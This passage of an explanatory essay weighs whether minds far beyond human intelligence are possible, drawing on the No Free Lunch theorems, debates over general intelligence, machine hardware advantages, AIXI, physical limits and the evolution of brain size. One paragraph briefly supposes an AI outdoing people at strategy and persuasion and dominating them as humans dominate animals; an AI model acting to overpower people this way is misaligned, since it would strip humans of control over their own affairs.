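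MIRI replied to Chollet that the real world has patterns, and in the prospecting example a pattern can give one prospector an advantage. Suppose geology rules out the layouts 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, in which the middle plot differs from both its neighbours. Over the six remaining layouts, the first prospector finds gold seven times and the second five. The theorem no longer applies because, as Igel and Toussaint explain, it holds for a set of equally likely functions only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that for each function in the set, the set also contains every function made by shuffling the same values among the candidates. The six layouts don't meet this condition, because they include 0, 0, 1 but not 0, 1, 0.

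Few sets of problems are closed under permutation. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of layouts for three plots are, and only 31 of the 65,535 for four plots. This alone doesn't settle the matter, because the set of problems found in nature wasn't chosen at random. A better reason to doubt that this set is closed is that in most real problems, similar candidates have somewhat similar values. A recipe with a gram more salt, for example, tastes much the same. Igel and Toussaint prove that if neighbouring candidates can never differ in value by the largest amount possible, the set of problems isn't closed under permutation.

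Wolpert doesn't claim that the world is uniform either. The 1997 paper calls it "certainly true" that the problems people face in practice are not all equally likely. But Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that this alone doesn't show which algorithm is better. If geology had ruled out 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 instead, the second prospector would have won by seven to five. An algorithm does well when it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on, and we need a reason to think that it is.

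*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) likewise argues that anyone who replaces the uniform distribution with another has to justify the replacement. It also cites the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's objection that the uniform distribution is a strong assumption, because anyone who adopts it is certain in advance that the world has no patterns to learn. Choosing between these assumptions raises the old philosophical problem of how past experience can justify any prediction. That problem is real, but it applies equally to the belief that humans are better than lizards at planning, so it gives no special reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible.

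Some direct evidence about which patterns real problems share comes from *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023). They argue that data from very different fields tend to have short descriptions and that neural networks prefer such data. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged the entries into images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables had nothing in common with photographs, the networks learned to make good predictions. The networks' preference for simple patterns was enough to account for most of that success. The language model GPT-3 also favoured simple number sequences, as did untrained language models with random settings. These results explain how one learner can do well in many fields, but they don't show that it could be the best in each.

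The theorem also leaves out speed. Wolpert and Macready count only the number of different candidates an algorithm tries, and they state that measures such as running time are outside the scope of their results. Two machines that make identical choices therefore count as equal, even if one is a thousand times faster. The theorem also doesn't cover algorithms that waste effort by trying the same candidate twice, so one searcher can be worse than another overall even in a world without patterns. For example, a prospector who dug plot A twice would find gold in only half a plot per layout on average, while every other prospector would average one.

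Training for games is a more surprising exception. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, study self-play, in which players practise against one another to produce a champion. They judge the champion by the worst result any opponent could inflict on it. Suppose practice has shown that move A never leads to anything worse than a draw, while one reply to move B wins for the opponent. Testing other replies to B is then pointless, because B's worst case is already worse than A's. A training method that skips those tests does better, on average over all possible games, than one that keeps testing B. AlphaZero also learned through self-play, though in a far more complicated way. The exception doesn't extend to ordinary biological evolution, which produces no champion, so it doesn't affect Hoel's comparison.

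### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) use the theorem differently. They accept that machines can greatly exceed people, but deny that either can be general. They argue that evolution made humans good at the tasks that survival required. Walking through a cluttered room feels easier to us than playing chess, but is harder for machines. They say we think of ourselves as general because we can't see which abilities we lack.

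A person can train to become a doctor, a plumber or a chess player, so one could reply that humans are general in another sense. Goldfeder and colleagues answer with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because he shows how far human training can go in chess, yet programs play much better and are no longer particularly difficult to write.

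This example supports the case for superhuman machines at least as much as the case against general ones. If the best human player in history is weak by any objective measure, human performance in chess was never close to the best possible. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the same in other areas where human judgement is systematically poor, such as statistics with very many variables. As in Towell's reply to Chollet, the claim that evolution specialized human minds counts against Kelly's suggestion that human intelligence might be the limit.

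They propose that AI research aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. This goal is very ambitious for a paper that argues against generality, because a system that could learn to beat people at any human task would come close to general superiority, even if it had to learn the tasks one at a time or train a separate copy for each.

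They do reject the idea that a single system could be the best at everything. With finite resources, a system that concentrates on one task should beat a system that spreads the same resources over many. Tasks can also interfere with one another when a network trains on several at once, although training on related tasks can help, and experiments are needed to find out how much skill carries over. They doubt that an AI that both predicted protein structures and folded laundry would match a specialist at either task, unless it contained specialized parts and sent each task to the right one.

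That exception matters a lot, because a superintelligence doesn't have to be uniform inside. The argument from finite resources also compares a generalist with specialists that have the same resources, not with people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that performance depends only on computing resources and that matching the best human takes 5 units on each of 100 tasks. A generalist that spreads 1,000 units evenly has 10 for each task, so it beats the best human at all 100. A specialist that uses 1,000 units on one task beats the generalist there by a wide margin. The rule about specialists and the claim of general superiority are both true in this example. Limited resources would rule out general superiority only if machines couldn't get enough to pass the human level on every task.

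### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, had argued about the same question in public in December 2025. The Decoder reported that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks the term means human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialized. His example was again chess, at which he said humans "suck" because our brains are too slow and have too little memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

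Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he counted a system as general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considered human brains and today's large AI models approximately general in this sense. In response to the chess example, he said it was amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747, even if Carlsen doesn't play chess perfectly.

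Goldfeder and colleagues begin their answer by distinguishing universal intelligence from general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, as the ability to adapt to any computable task with enough time and resources. They deny that humans have either. Even if a brain could in principle run any computation, which they don't consider obvious, a real brain has limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

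They have a good point about resources, the same one that counted against Deutsch. But the tiny fraction of all possible problems that humans can solve is a misleading measure, because most possible functions are, as the gold example suggests, patternless, and no mind can learn them. The relevant problems are those that have a learnable pattern and that somebody cares about, and Hassabis's examples show that humans can learn to solve many of them. Chess programs show that humans can learn a task and still be far from doing it as well as possible.

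The dispute is partly about what a word means. Both sides agree that humans can learn an impressive variety of things, that finite minds must specialize, and that machines can beat people at tasks people invented. Neither position implies that machines will stay below the human level at any particular task.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) offer a more careful version of Kelly's view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. They think it cannot be reduced to a single number without arbitrary choices, because someone would have to list all the kinds of task and decide how much each should count. One model might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give a very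 different score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange". By this they mean that it combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and sometimes mixes brilliant insights with errors that few people would make. For example, an image classifier may work well on ordinary photographs but mislabel one after a change too slight for people to notice. Some critics take such failures as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers responded consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

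A single result, whether strength at chess or a strange failure, therefore doesn't show whether a system is intelligent overall. This weakens a common argument from sceptics, who sometimes treat a silly mistake by a language model as proof that it is unintelligent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that a system with a mixed profile is much more likely than one that outperforms people in virtually all intellectual tasks, because we will probably keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from us. A different design is a good reason to expect uneven abilities, but a machine's weakest abilities could still be above the human level. A machine might be twice as good as people at reading facial expressions and a million times as good at arithmetic. In early 2026 they could point to everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity as areas where AI struggled, but that is poor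 evidence that AI will always be worse than people at something.

### Better at everything that matters

The computer scientist Ed Felten had already explained, in reply to Kelly, how one mind can be more intelligent than another even if intelligence has no single scale. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on a Princeton University blog, Felten uses the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who must run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. These are separate skills, but every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than Felten because they are all far better at each skill.

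This kind of superiority avoids the problem of weights. Suppose a machine scores $a_i$ on ability $i$ and a human scores $h_i$. If $a_i > h_i$ for every ability, then

$$\sum_i w_i a_i > \sum_i w_i h_i$$

for any positive weights $w_i$. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's two models would disagree about the size of the machine's lead but not about who was ahead. Kelly is right that no one can rank an octopus against a parrot, if each is better at something. That doesn't prevent us from ranking two minds when one is better at everything.

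A reader of Felten's post objected that we know the component skills of a centre fielder but not those of intelligence. This is a fair objection to any claim of superiority in every dimension. If we divide abilities finely enough, we can probably always find one at which some human wins, such as guessing what a particular old friend will find funny. The usual definition of superintelligence allows for this by requiring superiority at *virtually* all cognitive tasks. Felten expects machines to overtake us in more and more dimensions over a long period, rather than all at once.

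Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to be possible and extremely dangerous. On a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they nevertheless agree with the sceptics that intelligence isn't a simple scalar quantity. They also accept that progress can run into bottlenecks and that more intelligence doesn't always bring more power. But they point out that humans are far beyond chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either. They see no reason why a similar gap couldn't open between machines and us.

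Humans dominate other animals without being better than them at everything. Squirrels are better at remembering where they buried acorns, and bats can find their way by echolocation. These abilities don't help them when people decide to cut down a forest, because the outcome depends on language, planning and technology. Similarly, an AI could have a lasting weakness and still outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion. A remaining human advantage would protect people more if the AI needed that ability and couldn't get it another way. For example, if robots never learned to do skilled manual work, even a brilliant AI would need people to maintain its power stations and chip factories, though it might pay them to do so.

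## The view that there is ample room above human intelligence

People who expect machines to go far beyond human intelligence mostly argue from engineering. A brain and a computer are both physical devices that process information, but a computer can have more and faster parts, and it can do some things no brain can, such as copy itself exactly. On this view, human intelligence is only the level that one species has reached, and there is no particular reason for progress in machines to stop at that level.

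### The case from Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) responds to B. V. Bowden's claim on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine, his term for a superintelligence, for twice the money. That machine could design better machines and set off the intelligence explosion that Chollet later called impossible.

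The argument for an intelligence explosion assumes an ultraintelligent machine, so it can't show that one is possible. Good's claim about cost would show it, but he gave no argument for it. He expected computers to pulse about a million times faster than brains, but he used the comparison only to work out what design an ultraintelligent machine would need. He also mentioned an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they were, the argument from nature would fail at its first step. Nothing whales do suggests that they are, so the comparison is better evidence that intelligence depends on more than the number of neurons.

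Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI until 2015, made this case to general readers in *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), which calls the human level a "minor pit stop" on the way to the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Muehlhauser writes that a village idiot is much further in intelligence from a mouse than from Einstein, though the gap with Einstein may seem vast. Machines had already far surpassed people at arithmetic, and Muehlhauser expected them to do the same at chess and driving within another twenty years. Muehlhauser saw "no reason in principle" why they could not surpass us at technology design or general reasoning "by a similar margin".

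The words "in principle" make this a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. A similar margin is also hard to define. A calculator multiplies millions of times faster than a person and almost never makes a mistake, but every step of those problems is known in advance. Designing a jet engine involves deciding what to try and then waiting for tests, so no designer could be a million times faster than today's engineers in the same sense.

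Besides arithmetic and chess, Muehlhauser's essay cites the physical advantages of machines, as Bostrom does. In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom said that the limits of information processing are far higher in machines than in biological tissue, and that this "comes down to physics". Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another web page accompanying their 2025 book. They write that physics permits geniuses that think tens of thousands, perhaps even billions, of times faster than humans, never eat or sleep, and can copy themselves and trade experiences. These advantages don't depend on any improvement in the quality of their thinking.

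### Brains and computers compared

Bostrom's 2014 book lists ten such advantages, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list. The table below shows some of them.

| | Human brain | Digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one component | At most about 200 firings per second | About 2 billion cycles per second |
| Signal speed | At most 120 metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second |
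| Number of components | Just under 100 billion neurons | As many as people can build, power and cool |
| Working memory | Four or five items | As much as the hardware holds |
| What a new one knows at the start | Nothing that its parents learned | Everything that the original learned |

The ten-millionfold speed difference between processors and neurons matters most when each step of a task depends on the one before. A neuron can fire about 100 times in half a second, so anything the brain does that quickly can involve only about 100 steps in a row. A calculation with a million such steps would take more than an hour at 200 steps per second, while a 2-gigahertz processor could do it in half a millisecond. Brains compensate by doing many things at once, which works well for recognizing a face but poorly for long division.

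It doesn't follow that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person. Suppose a single processor had to imitate 100 billion neurons by updating them one after another, 200 times each for every second of thought. At one update per cycle, a second of thought would take it 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. For this kind of reason Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to run a vast number of parts at once, as the brain does. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine such a machine, in which every neuron has circuits of its own. If it takes 1,000 transistor switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, the machine's speed relative to a brain is

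$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ switches per second}}{100 \text{ spikes per second} \times 1{,}000 \text{ switches per spike}} = 10{,}000$$

Depending on their arrangement, similar components would be 10,000 times slower or 10,000 times faster than a brain. The estimate covers transmitting a spike but not the processing that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists disagree about how many transistors that processing would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 switches in a row. Even if it needed 100,000, the machine would be 100 times faster than a person. Nobody has built such a machine, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure as evidence of what physics allows, not as a forecast.

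Signal speed limits how large a brain can be and still work as a single unit. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, a nerve signal can cover at most 60 centimetres each way, while light can cover 1,500 kilometres, so Bostrom points out that a machine could be about the size of a dwarf planet. A machine that large could not make full use of its speed, however, because a message would take 10 million cycles of a 2-gigahertz processor to cross it. Light travels only 15 centimetres in one cycle. Designers therefore have to trade size against speed, though they can still have a lot of both. A machine whose parts worked 1,000 times faster than neurons could be 1.5 kilometres across, because light would cross it in a thousandth of the time a nerve signal takes to cross a 60-centimetre brain.

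Machines also have far more memory. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. He suggests that a larger working memory might let a mind grasp at once relationships that people can handle only by laborious calculation. Towell made a similar argument against Chollet. Good was less impressed by storage than by recall, the human ability to find the relevant item when it is needed, which he considered nearly magical. He thought a person could learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, which a computer of the 1960s could already hold.

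Programs can be copied and can share what they learn in ways that have no real counterpart in biology. Every human surgeon has to train for many years, but a program that had learned surgery could be running in a thousand hospitals by the next day. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronize their databases every hour, so that whatever one copy learns becomes available to all of them. If 10,000 copies each spent an hour on a different part of a job and then pooled the results, each would have the benefit of 10,000 hours of work, or about five working years. Pooling works only if the copies store knowledge in the same format. Genewein and colleagues mention another limitation, which is that a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always contain what a learner needs to make good decisions itself.

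Genewein and colleagues give a similar list in a table of digital advantages. They add that machines can take in information quickly, since current language models read several books in seconds, and that a program can be moved to a better computer. They stress that all these advantages grow as computers improve. They also name some drawbacks, such as that digital computing could in principle use more energy than analogue computing. Another comes from Lawrence, who argues that people form compact, abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on information only slowly. A machine without this bottleneck might therefore never learn to form such models. Training on human writing seems to give language models at least some of our abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

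Two of the machine advantages Muehlhauser described look weaker now than in 2011. He expected designers to build machines around approximations of ideal reasoning, and he expected those machines to inspect and edit their own workings. Today's leading systems are neural networks whose numerical settings come from training. *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case against building superintelligence, emphasizes that engineers cannot explain why such a system makes a given choice. A developer can change any setting in a network, but that is of limited use without knowing what the setting does.

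### Would progress stop near the human level?

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off around the human level, at least if one counts what groups of AI systems can do together. They are more confident that a large organization of machines could far exceed people than that any single machine could.

MIRI argues that an AI that could do everything the smartest humans can do would still have its advantages in speed and memory. A machine whose thinking was only as good as the best people's would therefore already be ahead of them overall. Muehlhauser quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's answer, "Yes, but only briefly," to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.

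This argument is persuasive, but it depends on the machine having speed to spare. The first machine to match a good engineer might do so by trying a thousand times as many ideas, and it would then need much of its hardware advantage just to keep up. That probably would not last. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued for five years, the same money would pay for about a thousand times as many copies of the machine.

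### Faster minds and better minds

Most of these advantages provide more thinking, which isn't necessarily better thinking. A dog that thought a thousand times faster presumably still wouldn't learn algebra, and neither would a thousand dogs. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumes that an increase in speed alone doesn't count as an increase in intelligence. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. On these terms, no amount of speed would turn a human-level mind into a superintelligence. Chalmers still thinks it unlikely that human processing is close to the physical limits, but he treats greater speed and greater intelligence as separate possibilities.

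One reply is that the results matter more than the label. An organization of fast, human-level minds might meet Genewein and colleagues' standard of beating tens of thousands of experts. Yudkowsky and Soares add that modest advantages can be enough for dominance, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. The example supports their point poorly, because smallpox and local allies did much to decide those wars. The reply is still useful for judging how dangerous AI could be, but less so for judging whether a better kind of mind is possible.

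It also assumes that more minds get more done, which readers debated in the comments on *Superintelligence 5*. One commenter had counted significant advances in science and technology using four different lists. Advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists, guessing from the number of journals, rose by about as much, so the total would have hardly changed. Someone who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, replied that the easy discoveries go first. The original experiment, which won a Nobel Prize, was fairly simple, but a few years later a publishable result required a stack of nearly perfect layers with wires in exact places. If that is the explanation, extra minds help, because progress would slow down without them.

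The first commenter instead blamed the way science is organized, saying that scientists can't read or even notice most of what other scientists produce. If that is right, machines would have an advantage, since copies that share memories wouldn't have to read one another's papers. Bostrom makes the related point that a group of identical programs with a common goal would avoid much of the conflict that makes large human organizations inefficient.

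Bostrom also argues that each form of superintelligence could lead to the others. A fast mind or a large collective could do the research needed to build a mind of higher quality, so in the long run all three forms could accomplish the same things. But this argument assumes that minds of much higher quality are possible, which a sceptic disputes.

Better evidence about quality comes from the human mind. Working out the layout of a room from the light on our retinas takes a massive amount of computation but feels effortless, while a textbook geometry problem feels hard. Bostrom argues that this is because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision but has to solve geometry problems with clumsy general-purpose thinking. A mind with equally specialized machinery for engineering or programming might find those as easy as we find seeing. Human brains are also only about three and a half times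 the size of chimpanzees', and Bostrom infers that much larger changes in design could have even greater effects. In a 2009 piece for Edge, he wrote that such qualitative advantages are harder to predict than gains in processing power and memory but may be more important. These are good reasons to think that better minds than ours are possible, but they don't show how much better those minds could be.

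Extra speed can also improve answers, because a fast machine can examine more options before it chooses. But Genewein and colleagues warn that simply checking more options fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess. There are too many options to check, so progress has come mainly from better ways of narrowing the search.

### What AIXI shows

Genewein and colleagues also consider AIXI, the best agent that anyone can define, though no computer can run it. It starts by giving more weight to simpler hypotheses about its surroundings, and updates these weights as evidence comes in. It explores only when it expects the knowledge to be useful later.

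Legg and Hutter's measure weights environments in the same way, so AIXI gets the highest possible score. For every agent $\pi$,

$$\Upsilon(\pi) \le \Upsilon(\text{AIXI})$$

A program that specializes in one set of tasks may do better than AIXI on those tasks, but no program can beat it on average across all computable environments. So "the most intelligent possible agent" has a precise meaning on at least one reasonable definition of intelligence.

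It says very little about machines that people could build. If machines can at least match humans, then

$$\Upsilon(\text{human}) \le \Upsilon(\text{best buildable machine}) \le \Upsilon(\text{AIXI})$$

The argument from nature is about the gap between the human score and the score of the best machine that could be built. The theory fixes only the top of the scale, which is AIXI's score. Nobody can calculate any of these three scores exactly. The definition of AIXI would also be the same if physics allowed no minds more intelligent than humans.

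Computable programs can approximate AIXI, and in theory they improve steadily with more computing power, with no special barrier at the human level. But the simplest versions need an extreme amount of computation, because each extra bit of hypothesis length roughly doubles the number of hypotheses to check. Ten million times as much computing power would therefore extend the search by only about 23 bits, or roughly three characters of text. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a language model on much of the internet may be a far more practical way to approximate the part of AIXI that makes predictions. They take this as some reason to think that current methods could lead to superintelligence, but they say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

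Even if the scores were known, the size of the gap would depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares reliability with the average time between failures. If a system improves from 99% correct answers to 99.9999%, its reliability rises by less than one percentage point, but it goes from failing once in every 100 tasks to once in a million, so the average time between failures becomes 10,000 times longer. This complicates Chollet's comparison of intelligence to a nearly round ball, because a small step towards perfection on one scale can be an enormous improvement on another.

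### The limits that the view accepts

People who see ample room above us accept that intelligence has limits but deny that humans are near them. Landauer's principle is one of the physical limits on Genewein and colleagues' list. It sets the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information:

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, $E$ is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Even if all 100 billion neurons fired 200 times a second, that would allow about 350 million erasures per firing. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is even higher, at about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter.

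Engineers may never be able to use most of this room, because the practical limits on energy efficiency may fall far short of the thermodynamic ones. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a forum post by a critic, attributes to Yudkowsky the view that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. In a passage the post quotes, Yudkowsky says that ATP synthase, an enzyme that supplies cells with energy, may be close to perfectly efficient, but that it is over 1.5 billion years old. He adds that brains do things evolution started on much more recently, and that they have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can fire again. According to *Brain Efficiency*, another forum post, if the brain is a million times below the practical limits, hardware could improve about a millionfold after matching it. If the brain is already near those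 limits, machines will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it. The brain could be near them even if Yudkowsky is right about thermodynamics.

However, efficiency limits only how much computing a machine gets from each watt, and a machine can use more watts. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains, and could do as much computing as they do if its computers were as efficient. MIRI concedes that current hardware is much less energy efficient than the brain, so such a data centre would match far fewer brains today.

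Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, describes another kind of limit. For some planning problems, the best known exact methods take about twice as long for every item added, so a machine that is ten million times faster can handle only about 23 more items. But this is the worst case, and approximate methods often give good answers with far less work. Progress is also limited by the need for experiments, which Kelly stressed. Faster computers can replace some experiments with simulations, but they can't yet simulate whole organisms or economies precisely enough. Humans face all of these limits too, and a shared limit can prevent a large gap between people and machines only if people are already close to it.

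### Ceilings lower down

The comparison with neurons shows what physics would permit, but progress could stop much earlier. Ord lists several places where it might:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose a game that favoured its opponent, and would meet systems too chaotic to predict.
- **Resources.** A mind that used a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a single star, but our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
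- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its computing power than some unknown method would.
- **Training data.** The available data lack a lot of information about many fields, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
- **The starting system.** If AI systems design their own successors, progress may stall early because of weaknesses in the system that began the process.

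Ord also doubts that unlimited computing power would be enough for general superiority. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of training in which a program checks whether answers are right. Mathematics suits this method well. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. But no program can check in this way whether a peace plan is wise or a novel is good, so performance in fields like these could level off however much computing power a system has. Such uneven ability would be an extreme case of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence.

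None of the ceilings on Ord's list has to be at the human level. Training data is the most likely to be, because a system that learned only from human writing might do no better than the best of that writing. But a system can surpass its human examples wherever it can try things and check the results. Yudkowsky and Soares also see no reason to expect a bottleneck close to the human range. The lower ceilings may also be temporary. Engineers could get past a limit of silicon chips or neural networks by inventing a different kind of chip or algorithm, although nobody knows how long that would take.

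## Why natural brains stopped where they did

Physics seems to allow intelligence far beyond that of the human brain, yet no animal has evolved it. A sceptic can say that such intelligence isn't possible after all. The alternative is that it is possible but evolution was never likely to produce it.

### How much the absence counts

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows what this disagreement depends on. Let $p$ be the probability someone gives to vastly superhuman minds being possible before they look at nature. Let $q$ be the chance that evolution would have produced one on Earth by now if they are possible. If they are impossible, we are certain to find none, so

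$$P(\text{possible} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose someone starts from even odds that intelligence far beyond the human level is possible. If they think evolution would have had a 5% chance of producing it if it were possible, its absence in nature should lower their estimate only to about 49%. If they put that chance at 80%, their estimate should fall to about 17%.

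| Chance that evolution would have produced one by now | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 90% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 17% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

The argument from nature therefore needs a high value of $q$, and pointing out that no such creature exists does nothing to supply one.

The calculation also combines two cases, one in which living tissue could support such a mind and one in which only a machine could. Suppose someone gives each case a 25% probability and gives a 50% probability to such minds being impossible. Even if evolution had an 80% chance of producing any mind that tissue could support, it had no chance of producing one that only a machine could support. After finding no such mind in nature, this person should lower the probability for living tissue from 25% to about 6% and raise the probability for machines alone from 25% to about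 31%. The total probability that such minds are possible is then 37.5%, not 17%.

If a vastly superhuman species had evolved first, it might have prevented humans from ever evolving. In that case, people would find no such species whether or not evolution often produces them, so their absence would be weaker evidence than it looks. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

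Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, discuss drugs and genetic changes that might improve people, but their main question applies here too. If a change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Evolution has produced organs far more complex than anything engineers have designed, so anyone who hopes to do better should be able to explain why the improvement isn't already there. They accept three kinds of answer:

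- Changed trade-offs. A trait that cost our ancestors too much may be affordable now.
- Evolutionary restrictions. Engineers have materials and methods that evolution lacked.
- Value discordance. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and people want other things as well.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) divides the restrictions further. Evolution cannot make some things at all. It can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the design worse but a larger change would improve it. It can also run out of time. A good answer of any of these kinds is a reason to choose a lower $q$.

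### What a larger brain costs

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count brain cells by dissolving the tissue and counting the nuclei. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons, about what one would expect in a primate brain of its size. In every species she compared, from mice to people, a billion neurons use roughly the same energy, averaging 6 kilocalories a day. The human brain therefore needs about 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of the body's energy. She estimates that a chimpanzee has 28 billion neurons, which would need about 168 kilocalories a day.

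These are averages, and energy use per neuron varies widely between parts of the brain. According to *From fossils to mind*, a 2023 review of brain evolution, the cerebral cortex has roughly 20% of the brain's neurons but uses nearly 60% of its energy. The cortex, the part most involved in reasoning, therefore uses about 18 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, three times the average.

A gorilla can weigh more than a person but has a brain about a third the size. Herculano-Houzel suggests that great apes cannot gather enough raw food in a day to feed both a very large body and many more neurons. An ape-like ancestor would have needed 360 more kilocalories a day to support the 60 billion additional neurons that humans have. Cooking may have removed this limit, because cooked food takes less time to eat and yields more energy.

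Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, doubts that energy explains why only humans developed human-like intelligence. Animals can switch to richer foods, hunt in groups or save energy elsewhere in the body, and a cleverer animal is better at finding food. Powered flight also requires major changes to the body and its metabolism, yet it evolved several times. These are reasonable arguments that evolution can solve the energy problem, but the difficulty of solving it could still make human-like intelligence rare.

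The brain uses even more energy while it is growing than it does in adulthood. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to estimate its energy use from birth to adulthood. That use peaks in childhood, at a rate equal to 66% of the body's resting metabolism and 43% of the child's daily energy requirement. The body grows most slowly when the brain uses the most energy. Children therefore depend on adults for many years, and a still larger brain might have lengthened that period.

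A baby's head also has to fit through a pelvis that suits walking upright. More of the brain's growth could happen after birth, but Bostrom and Sandberg point out that slower maturation was far riskier for our ancestors than it is today. They conclude that a modest increase in brain growth might now be an improvement, since food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesarean sections. The gain from size alone might be small, though. They cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, so differences in size are associated with only about 11% of the variation in ability.

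Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that neither birth nor energy sets the real limit on brain size. He cites an analysis in which heat and energy alone would not stop the brain from growing until it was at least ten times its present size. He disagrees with Herculano-Houzel less than it seems, because he is asking how large a brain a body could support, while she is asking how large a brain a wild ape could find enough food for. Natural selection can stop brain growth at the food limit long before the brain reaches the largest size a body could support.

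### What evolution could not easily reach

Hofman thinks the real limit is wiring. If every unit in a network has its own connection to every other, the number of connections is

$$C = U(U-1)$$

where $U$ is the number of units. A thousand units need 999,000 connections, and two thousand need almost four million. Brains avoid most of this cost by connecting each unit to only a small fraction of the others, but the wiring still takes up more and more space. White matter, which consists mostly of long nerve fibres, makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans. Hofman predicts about half for a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the human size. Signals would also take longer to cross it.

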